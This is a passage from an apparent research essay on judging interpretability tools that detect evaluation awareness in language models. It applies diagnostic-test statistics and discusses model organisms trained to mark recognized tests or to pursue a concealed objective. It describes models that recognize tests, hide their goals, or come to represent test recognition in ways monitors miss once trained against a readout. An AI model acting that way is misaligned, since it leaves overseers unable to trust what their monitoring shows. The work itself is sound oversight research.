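In the example, this is (95 − 30) ÷ (165 − 100), which is 1, or 100%, the right answer. But the correction requires knowing f₂ almost exactly. If the developer had estimated its false-positive rate at 0.04 instead of 0.05, the corrected figure would be 78%. At 0.06 it would be 142%, which is impossible.

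Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested this correction in simulations. It worked well when the two tests had independent errors, but it could produce impossible values when the base rate was below 10% or above 90%, and it failed when the errors were clearly dependent. They also applied it to a study that had scored a cytology test for precancerous cells against biopsies, which are imperfect too. The correction raised the test's apparent true-positive rate from 65% to 89%, while a rival formula that had done worse in the simulations lowered it to 50%.

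The low base rate is a serious obstacle for readouts, because a model may recognize a test in only a few percent of ordinary transcripts. The larger obstacle is that nobody has measured f₂ for evaluation awareness on a closed model, because that would require transcripts with known answers. If the outside team had those transcripts, it could score its own tool directly.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

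Medical researchers use the term "discrepant resolution" for having an expert or a third test settle the cases where the tools disagree, then correcting the table. The FDA describes this remedy as "just a more complicated wrong solution" and works through an example.

A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The researchers give the other nine a definitive test, which confirms the new test's result for eight of them. After they correct the table, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test seems to catch 45 of 46 infected patients, or 98%. In fact 51 patients are infected, and the new test catches 44, or 86%. Both tests missed six infected patients, and the researchers didn't retest them because the two results agreed.

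Rechecking can only move cases from disagreement to agreement, so the agreement rate rises however unreliable the recheck is. Settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would raise it to about 98% on average.

The inflation is worse when the tools share mistakes. One outside tool in the earlier table is as accurate as the developer's, and the two tools' errors are correlated at 0.5. Among the 2,000 transcripts, both tools would miss about 20 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 50 of the others. Even if an infallible referee settled every disagreement, these roughly 70 shared mistakes would still be counted as correct answers. The outside tool would appear to catch 92% of real cases when it actually catches 70%.

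The referee therefore also needs to check some of the cases where the tools agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a way to estimate both error rates from such checks without assuming independent errors. For readouts, it makes sense to sample the joint flags and the joint negatives separately. In the example just given, nearly half of the 109 joint flags are wrong, so checking 20 of them would probably expose the problem. Only about 1% of the joint negatives are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about one missed case.

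This corrects the calculation, but it still requires a reference standard, meaning a method that reliably gives the right answer. One exists for Sood's question of whether an influence changed the model's answer. For evaluation awareness, a researcher who rereads the transcript can judge only whether it looks like a test. The FDA warns that resolving disagreements with a method that isn't itself a reference standard provides little or no usable information. Rerunning the developer's NLA on the disputed transcripts would be no better, though it would often seem to resolve the disagreement.

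### Several references in one

Another remedy is a composite reference, a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tools into one verdict. For example, Anthropic could count a transcript as a real case if an NLA, a probe or an SAE feature flags it. Whether this improves on a single tool depends on the rule. Suppose the developer has three tools whose errors are independent, each with a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The table applies four rules to the same 2,000 transcripts and shows how a perfect outside tool would score under each.

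| What counts as a real case | Real cases included (of 100) | Other cases included (of 1,900) | Perfect tool's apparent true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first tool flags it | 70 | 95 | 42% |
| Any of the three flags it | 97 | 271 | 26% |
| At least two flag it | 78 | 14 | 85% |
| All three flag it | 34 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

Counting any flag nearly eliminates missed cases but almost triples false alarms, so the perfect tool looks worse than it did when judged against a single tool. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* makes the general point that adding tests to a composite can make it less accurate. According to *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015), one commonly used composite is certain to improve on a single test only if its errors are independent of the new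 test's and no component ever raises a false alarm, a condition that no readout of activations meets.

Requiring all three flags has the reverse problem. The perfect tool appears to catch almost everything, but the composite leaves out 66 real cases, and these count as the tool's false alarms.

A majority vote does well in the table only because the errors there are independent. Three tools from one developer will probably share some mistakes, and the more they share, the closer their majority vote comes to the result of a single tool. A composite would gain more from evidence that doesn't come from activations, such as the model's open remarks about being tested, though these are rare in the cases that matter most here.

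The FDA accepts a composite reference standard if researchers define its rule independently of the new test's results, ideally before they collect any data. If a developer looks at its SAE features only when the outside probe and the NLA disagree, the probe's output helps to decide what counts as correct, and the probe's score will tend to be too high.

### Estimating both tools' errors without a reference

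In a more ambitious approach, Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, treat the true state as unknown in every case and infer the error rates of both tests from the pattern of their results. This is called a latent-class model because the class each case belongs to is hidden.

Two tools divide a group of transcripts into four cells: both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, and neither flags. If the errors are independent, the probabilities are

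P(both flag) = b·t₁t₂ + (1 − b)·f₁f₂

P(only the first flags) = b·t₁(1 − t₂) + (1 − b)·f₁(1 − f₂)

P(only the second flags) = b·(1 − t₁)t₂ + (1 − b)·(1 − f₁)f₂

The four must sum to 1, so the fourth adds no information. One group of transcripts therefore provides three numbers for five unknowns: b, t₁, f₁, t₂ and f₂. Many combinations of error rates would fit those numbers.

Hui and Walter use a second group with a different base rate and assume that each test's error rates are the same in both groups. The second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, its base rate.

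| Design | Numbers the data provide | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two tools, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Three tools, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Three tools, two groups | 14 | 8 |

With six numbers and six unknowns, the equations have two solutions. The second swaps real cases and non-cases, so a good tool appears to flag mostly non-cases. Assuming that one of the tools is better than chance is enough to rule out this second solution.

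Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. The similar rates are encouraging, though the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study as the second group.

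The model could be applied to an outside probe and a developer's NLA without anyone knowing the correct answer for any case, which makes it attractive for evaluation awareness. The two groups could be ordinary user traffic and safety evaluations. However, each of the model's assumptions would be doubtful.

The first problem is the assumption that a tool is equally accurate in both groups. Layout alone could trigger Devbunova's original probe, and user traffic and evaluations differ in layout as well as in base rate, so a tool's false-positive rate can differ greatly between them. Researchers could match the groups for layout, but the base rates might then be too similar. Similar base rates were a problem in a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis in livestock, *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*. The researchers had planned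 to use live animals and animals at slaughterhouses as their two groups, but infection rates were similar in both, so they had to merge the groups and make up for the lost information with prior assumptions about the accuracy of one of the tests.

Independent errors are an even stronger assumption. Hui and Walter considered this assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that it often fails because tests may work in a similar way, or may all do better on severe cases than on mild ones. The second reason applies even to readouts that share no data, prompts or principle. If both more reliably detect recognition of a blatant test than a vague suspicion, they will tend to miss the same cases.

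For example, two tools might each have a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, with errors that correlate at 0.5. If they were run on two groups with base rates of 5% and 50%, Hui and Walter's model would estimate a true-positive rate of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 for both, making them look much better than they are. The results wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model has six unknowns to match six numbers and would fit the data perfectly.

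Adding a third group wouldn't expose the error either, because changing the base rate only mixes the same real cases and non-cases in new proportions, and the wrong error rates fit every mixture equally well. A third tool is more useful because it leaves spare numbers for testing whether the tools' errors are correlated. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* analyzed results from five tests for the intestinal infection campylobacter on 623 patient samples. The best model allowed correlated errors among the three tests that used the same biochemical method. It also indicated that treating the traditional test, a bacterial culture, as the correct answer would have understated the accuracy of all the newer tests.

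But if two of the three tools make the same mistakes and the analysis ignores this, the model will tend to rate those two too highly and the third too low. This could easily happen with two tools from the developer and one from outside. The FDA cautions that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different error rates, so it recommends reporting a range of results under several assumptions. For the two tools above, that range would include 0.85 if their errors are independent and 0.70 if their errors correlate at 0.5.

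The calculation also finds only two groups of transcripts that account for the pattern of flags, and the researchers must label the hidden class "recognized a test" themselves. If both tools respond to benchmark layout, the calculation may accurately estimate how well they detect that layout rather than how well they detect test recognition.

### A standard that keeps changing

Medical laboratories can use the same version of a test for years, but a developer has to refit its readout for each new model and may also change the layer, the training text or the threshold. If an update to the developer's tool in the first example cut its false-positive rate to 0.01, the perfect outside tool's apparent true-positive rate would rise from 42% to 79%, even though that tool hadn't changed. An outside team that didn't know about the update might attribute the rise to improvements in its own tool.

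Changing only the layer that the developer's tool reads can reverse the verdict on an outside tool's finding. The blog essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an experiment in which Anthropic used NLAs to investigate a model trained to act on rumored biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An NLA at the usual depth revealed individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea behind them. An NLA retrained at the middle layer did. If an outside tool had found this idea, it would have been judged wrong when checked against the first NLA but right when checked against the second.

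A team can guard against changes in the developer's tool by recording its version and rerunning the old version on the same transcripts after each update. The developer has to keep the old version and allow the comparison. If outsiders can't inspect the tool, they can't estimate the error rates that the correction formula needs, or find out whether a disagreement comes from reading a different layer. The essay suggests asking the developer which layer and data it used to train its NLA, which positions it read, and whether any of the readings influenced the model's training.

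### Labels that teach and grade

The choice of reference also determines which findings can count as correct. Suppose an outside tool correctly detects strategic concealment, and the developer checks its detections against the 171 emotion vectors. Unless concealment happens to raise the score on one of those vectors, every correct detection will count as a false alarm. Even if the developer's tool has a suitable category, an outside tool gets no credit for drawing a finer distinction within it.

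In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues argue that the usual labels for SAE features can be superficial, because they describe what the most strongly activating texts have in common and not the feature itself. They instead insert the feature's direction into one of Google's Gemma models and fine-tune the later layers to write a short explanation. However, they train the tool on up to 48,000 of the usual labels, taken from the public website Neuronpedia, and score it by how often its explanations agree with Neuronpedia's labels for other features. The version trained on the most labels agreed on 52.3%, 56.1% and 80.5% of the features in three test sets.

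Meng and colleagues state that Neuronpedia's labels are not ground truth and that agreement with them doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. When they inspected 200 random features by hand, 155 had no coherent pattern in the texts that activated them. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

They therefore had a Qwen language model filter the labels before using them, then checked 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound. But the same Qwen model also judged whether the new explanations agreed with the labels, and its instructions told it to count broader, narrower and closely associated concepts as agreement. If the model tends to accept a certain kind of wrong label, those labels can pass the filter, the tool can learn to reproduce the errors, and the model can then mark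 them as correct.

The scores do show that the tool has learned something that carries over to new features. Before fine-tuning, the same Gemma model agreed with the labels at most 2.5% of the time. But the scores can't show whether the tool's explanations are better than the existing labels, and the tool was built to produce better ones. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the tool's explanation is "forever". The word that activates the feature most strongly is consistently "forever", so the tool's explanation seems more precise, but because the label is treated as the correct answer, the explanation can at best be scored as matching it.

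Other experiments in the paper depend less on the labels. When Meng and colleagues inserted a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the tool's explanation was "love of coffee". Neuronpedia has no label for that combination, so the tool couldn't have copied one. But these are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the tool fails on such combinations.

### Training against the tool

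The worst case is when a developer uses its tool's readings to train the model. While Anthropic trains an NLA, it leaves the examined model unchanged, so the model can't adapt to being read. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that this protection would disappear if a developer rewarded a model for producing activations that get harmless descriptions.

Suppose a developer penalized its model whenever an NLA description mentioned a test. Training would favor any change that made such descriptions rarer. The model might stop recognizing tests, which is what the developer wants. But it might instead keep recognizing them and represent this in a way the NLA doesn't pick up. Both changes would reduce the penalty equally, and the developer couldn't tell from the NLA's descriptions which had happened.

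If the second change occurred, the NLA's true-positive rate might fall from 0.7 to 0.1. In the original 2,000 transcripts, it would then flag 10 real cases and 95 others. A perfect outside tool scored against those flags would look worse because the NLA had stopped working. It would appear to catch 10 of 105 cases, or less than 10%, and 90 of its 100 correct flags would count as false alarms.

A weaker version of this can happen without an explicit reward. If a developer trains several candidate models and keeps the one with the fewest worrying readings, it may be selecting for good behavior or for activations that its tool misreads. The same applies to an outside tool once the developer uses it to debug training runs, as OpenAI plans to do with Goodfire's platform. A separate outside tool would be a better check, though it could still fail if it relied on the same information in the activations.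 The outside team would also need to withhold its readings until the developer had finished training and chosen a model, so that the readings couldn't influence the choice.

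## Testing both tools on states that were planted

Researchers need cases with a known answer to correct for a tool's errors or to measure how often two tools make the same mistake. Nobody has such cases for evaluation awareness in an ordinary model, but researchers can create them by training a model, called a model organism, to have a property they choose. The known answer comes from the training, so it does not depend on the developer's NLA or the outside team's probe.

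The simplest model organisms have one fixed property, such as a secret word, so one label covers the whole model. Evaluation awareness changes from prompt to prompt, so researchers must label each prompt separately.

### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism with such a label from Qwen3.5-27B. It adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognizes a test. An earlier organism wrote Python type hints during tests, which limited it to coding tasks. It had also learned in training to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test.

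The team invented a company called Guild AI, whose X100 models add § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents set in this world, and the team trained Qwen on them. The documents described the rule, and Qwen had to apply it to itself. It did so more reliably when a system prompt told it that it was an X100 model.

At this stage Qwen also reasoned at length about whether the prompt was a test and whether to add the sign. The team used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to cut these passages, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. The same training rewarded Qwen for adding the sign on benchmark prompts and for omitting it on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Across 16 datasets, the share of reasoning traces that said someone was evaluating the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, and the share that mentioned test questions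 fell from 10.1% to 3.4%.

To check that the sign tracks recognition, the team added a sentence to the X100 system prompt saying that the model was, or was not, being evaluated.

| Dataset | § with no statement | § when told it is a test | § when told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
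| Agentic Misalignment (staged office scenarios) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The MMLU questions have the same layout in all three columns, so the § sign isn't just a response to layout. But relying on a statement in the system prompt is easier than detecting a test without one. Without that statement, the organism added § to 72.4% of the prompts on which the original Qwen had mentioned a test question, and to 16.5% of the others. It added § to 10.6% of the prompts on which the original had suspected it was being evaluated, compared with 23.7% of the others. The organism therefore mostly marks prompts that look like exam questions, which is different from recognizing a safety test.

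The second stage of training may have contributed to this, because it rewarded § on benchmarks and punished it on chats, which made § partly a label for the dataset. The absence of § also means little in the staged office scenarios, some of which tempt the model to blackmail someone. The original Qwen suspected an evaluation in 13.5% of its responses to these scenarios, but the organism almost never adds § there, even when told it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues consider the scenarios too different from the training data.

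### Ten probes, 22 lens readouts and an oracle

The team built every tool on the original Qwen so that none could learn what the § sign meant. They then applied the tools to the organism's activations before any § appeared. Four of the ten probes came from contrasting prompts, and the other six came from passages in which the original Qwen openly remarked on a test. The 22 J-lens readouts used different word lists or combined them differently. The team asked the activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

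All three methods did best at the assistant header, just before the model starts to reason. The table gives each method's AUC at that position for predicting whether the organism would add the sign, including both J-lens readouts compared earlier. The probe, the extended word list and the oracle's question are each the best of their kind.

| Benchmark | Probe | J-lens as Anthropic published it | J-lens with extended word list | Activation oracle |
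|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |
| Median without BBH | 0.527 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.562 |

The last row is a fairer summary because a tool can score well on BBH by detecting the kind of prompt. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

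The extended word list's median of 0.717 is probably too high for another reason. The team chose it because it had the highest median of 22 readouts on these same four benchmarks, so part of its lead will be due to luck. Its results were much weaker under other system prompts, where its AUC at the assistant header was 0.530 and 0.492 on MMLU, 0.566 on TruthfulQA and 0.588 on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

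The probe and the oracle also look weaker next to their controls. The team chose layers for 12 neutral directions in the same way as for the probes. The 95th percentile of these directions had a median AUC of 0.692 across the benchmarks, above the best probe's 0.661. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. With the fine-tuning switched off, the best of its 18 readouts still reached 0.580, so training it to read activations added about 0.05.

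Anthropic's readout may have done badly because its evaluation words, "fictional" and "simulation", suit a staged scenario better than an exam question, and the organism mostly marks exam questions. The readout compares those two words with 100 unrelated words such as "bicycle". Its AUC of 0.531 is good evidence that it misses recognition of exam questions, but weak evidence about how it would do on a blackmail scenario.

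Even 0.717 would be too low for most uses. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with that AUC catches about 32% of real cases at a false-positive rate of 10%. The tools in the earlier examples, which catch 80% at the same false-positive rate, would need an AUC of about 0.93. No method came close to 0.93 on all four benchmarks, and the team concludes that none is reliable.

The direction from 16 contrasting pairs of prompts was the best one for steering. On WildChat, adding it raised the rate of § from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. As a probe on the same dataset, it did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.477. The steering results make it hard to explain this score by saying that the tools found nothing relevant. A direction can push the model toward treating a prompt as a test even if the model's own recognition mostly lies along other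 directions. An outside team that validated its probe only by steering would have missed that the probe couldn't detect this recognition.

The team scored each method separately, but the organism could also show whether two tools share mistakes. Suppose that among 100 prompts with the sign, an outside probe and a developer's tool each flag 70, and both flag the same 58. The correlation between their results given the true state is then

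ρ = (0.58 − 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.43

The same calculation on prompts without the sign would give the correlation between the two tools' false alarms, which matters more for trusting a joint flag. Errors in the label would distort both correlations. For example, if the organism recognized a test but left out the sign, two accurate tools would both flag the prompt, and their correct flags would be counted as a shared false alarm.

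### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a state for an investigator to discover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had given a hidden objective. Those researchers had first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, including a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

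The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper about the model under investigation. The agent could talk to that model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE, or search the training data. To succeed, the agent had to go beyond listing the model's odd habits and establish in its report that the model knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

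| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

The pretraining text contained the documents about the invented paper, and agents that could search only this text often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents with access to all the data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA was therefore most useful when an agent had no data or was searching in the wrong place. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found, but it helped them connect those habits to a cause. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for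 reward model biases.

Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on text containing the invented paper, which makes the NLA's success more impressive. The test still favored the NLA in two ways. First, an NLA at the usual depth misses the idea behind this model's habits, as noted earlier, and the team placed both tools at a layer where previous research had located a feature for that idea. An auditor facing an unknown objective wouldn't have that information. Second, the team revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internal states. The change was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it helps a tool that reads those states.

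The NLA also started as a copy of the organism, so its own weights held knowledge of the invented paper. Li and colleagues found with their invented people that a verbalizer can answer from knowledge in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training drew out the organism's latent knowledge. Whether the answer came from the activation or the verbalizer's weights may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it matters when comparing the NLA with a probe on the same activation. Applying an NLA built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the organism's activations would help separate the two sources.

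### Reading a fine-tuned copy with the original's verbalizer

The secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues was that kind of test, using twelve fine-tuned copies of the four open-weight models for which Anthropic had released NLAs. The verbalizers came from the original models and had not been trained on the secret words, but the secret word still appeared in their descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions.

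This matters for anyone who can't afford to train a new verbalizer after every update. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. Both results concern closely related versions. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned their copies with small adapters, which change a model much less than training a new one does, so their result doesn't show that a verbalizer for one generation of Claude would work on the next.

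Their study also shows that an audit's success depends on which positions the auditor reads. Suppose an audit of a transcript succeeds if at least one description names the word. Reading 5% of the positions, chosen with a simple model of the chat's structure, preserved 95.8% of the success rate from reading every position, while reading the same number chosen at random preserved 59.4%. Two teams with identical verbalizers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model has a secret. However, the structural model had learned from labeled transcripts of the same kind, which an auditor looking for an unknown state wouldn't have.

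### Checking that a tool could have found the state

When a tool finds nothing, the state may be absent, or the tool may be unable to detect it at that token. Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 calibration protocol is designed to distinguish these two cases. It came out of research on how four open-weight models decide to refuse requests.

The protocol begins with positive controls, cases where the tool should give a high reading. One experiment on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct tested whether the direction for refusal lies in a subspace built from three moral directions. The tool measured how much of a direction's length falls inside the subspace, from 0 to 1. Moral directions held out as positive controls scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the last token before the reply. For random directions that matched the spread of the model's activations, the 95th percentile was 0.557.

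At this token, a low score can't show that a direction is unrelated to the moral directions. The held-out moral directions are known to be related, yet they score lower than many random directions. If the refusal direction had scored 0.42, it would also have scored lower than many random directions, but that wouldn't have shown it was unrelated.

The reason is that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio:

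PR = (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction of the activations. PR is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, but only about 1.5 if the variances are 8, 1 and 1. At the last token before OLMo's reply, PR was 14.7. A typical random direction in a space of n dimensions has about √(k/n) of its length in a subspace of k dimensions. With k = 3 and n = 14.7, this gives 0.45, which is in the middle of the range for the positive controls. At the tokens of the request, PR averaged about 40, which would lower the typical random score to 0.27 and make a real relationship easier to detect.

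All four models had a similar bottleneck just before the reply, with a PR between about 9 and 15. In the marker experiment, the neutral directions also reached their highest scores at the assistant header. The same kind of bottleneck could explain this, though Qwen3.5-27B wasn't among Reblitz-Richardson's models.

If a tool fails its positive control, the researcher should try another token or another measure. For evaluation awareness, prompts that openly announce a test could serve as the positive control, as long as both teams read them at the layer and token they plan to use on disputed transcripts.

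The protocol's second step is an independent check that an intervention works. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped harmful content into the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's moral judgment changed consistently, which showed that the method worked. The effect on refusal was so erratic that the method had looked broken, but this was because the model was already refusing 83% to 100% of the time, which left refusal almost no room to rise. The marker experiment has a similar ceiling on MMLU, where steering toward evaluation raised the rate of § only from 99.7% to 99.9%, compared with 5.0% to 40.8% on HarmBench.

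Steering results can also be checked against random directions, and one of Reblitz-Richardson's own results failed this check. Steering Llama along a direction for harmfulness had appeared to reverse 23% of its replies. In a later test, that direction reversed none, while the 95th percentile for random directions of equal length was 61% of replies reversed at one strength and 83% at another.

The third step is to calculate, before running an experiment, how small an effect it could detect. For one comparison on Llama, saved data gave a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9, and no feasible number of extra cases would have made it useful. The same calculation applies to comparing tools. If the developer's tool catches 80% of planted cases and an outside tool catches 70%, each tool needs about 290 planted cases to have an 80% chance of revealing the difference at the usual 5% significance level.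 (This assumes that each tool gets its own cases. If both run on the same cases and tend to miss the same ones, fewer will do.)

Finally, researchers should state which layer they read and whether the model's decision was already settled by that layer. Reblitz-Richardson compared how strongly adding and removing harmful content affected refusal, and scored the imbalance between the two effects. At layer 16, the score was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, which suggested that Llama's refusals were unusually hard to undo. But Llama's decision was already settled before layer 16. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, and the difference between the models fell from about 1.03 to 0.26.

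The evidence for the protocol comes from one research program, which demonstrated each failure on only one or two of its four models. It is unknown how often the same failures affect other tools. The checks need little extra computing, so there is a good case for using them anyway.

### Whether planted states are a fair test

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted state may be easier to detect, or stranger, than a natural one. Donnelly and colleagues accept that it may be easier to detect, because their organism responds to conspicuous cues and the sign is itself a way of expressing awareness. They see this as a reason to take the tools' failure seriously, since a tool that can't detect recognition of an exam question is unlikely to detect a faint suspicion.

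That argument works only if the organism isn't also harder to read for some other reason. The organism went through three rounds of training, and its responses are often between half and a fifth as long as the original's. The training could have moved the organism's representation of a test away from the directions the tools learned on the original Qwen. If so, the tools might do better on an unaltered model.

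Some evidence suggests that the changes were limited. The organism's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 88.4% on MMLU and from 85.9% to 81.6% on TruthfulQA. The best steering direction came from the original Qwen and still had a large effect on the organism, so at least part of the representation survived. A more direct test would train a probe to predict the sign from the organism's own activations. If that probe did very well on new datasets, the information would be present and the existing tools would be missing it. If it did no better than chance, the information might not be readable at that token, and the other tools' failure there would be little evidence against them.

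Conversely, a verbalizer that often names a planted word could still easily miss a deception. The model copies in Torrielli and colleagues' study had learned to hint at a single word, and the prompts asked for the secret, so the word was probably active through much of each conversation. Descriptions relevant to the planted word made up 30% of the total for the larger Gemma model and 16% for Llama. On a dataset of honest and dishonest replies, descriptions relevant to lying made up only 1.0% for Gemma and 2.3% for Llama. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since a lie may affect only part of a reply and many of the replies were honest.

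Some planted states may also be difficult for one kind of tool but not another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though methods that analyze its internal mechanisms can detect it. A fair comparison therefore needs model organisms with secret words, which favor a verbalizer, as well as ones with triggers like this, which could favor a probe.

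Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend testing methods in realistic settings with a known answer before using them in the real world, and validating them on at least dozens of varied tasks. The marker experiment used one organism made with one training recipe, and Donnelly and colleagues say that repeating it would be costly. Organisms that learned the same state in different ways would be especially useful, because a tool's success on all of them would be less likely to depend on a side effect of one recipe.

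For a closed model, someone also has to plant the state in a copy of that model, because tests on an organism built from Qwen can't show the error rates of an NLA fitted to Claude. Only the developer can train such a copy or let others do it. The outside team could write the training documents and keep the labels sealed until both tools had given their readings. The developer's engineers would have to run the training without telling their interpretability colleagues what was in the documents.
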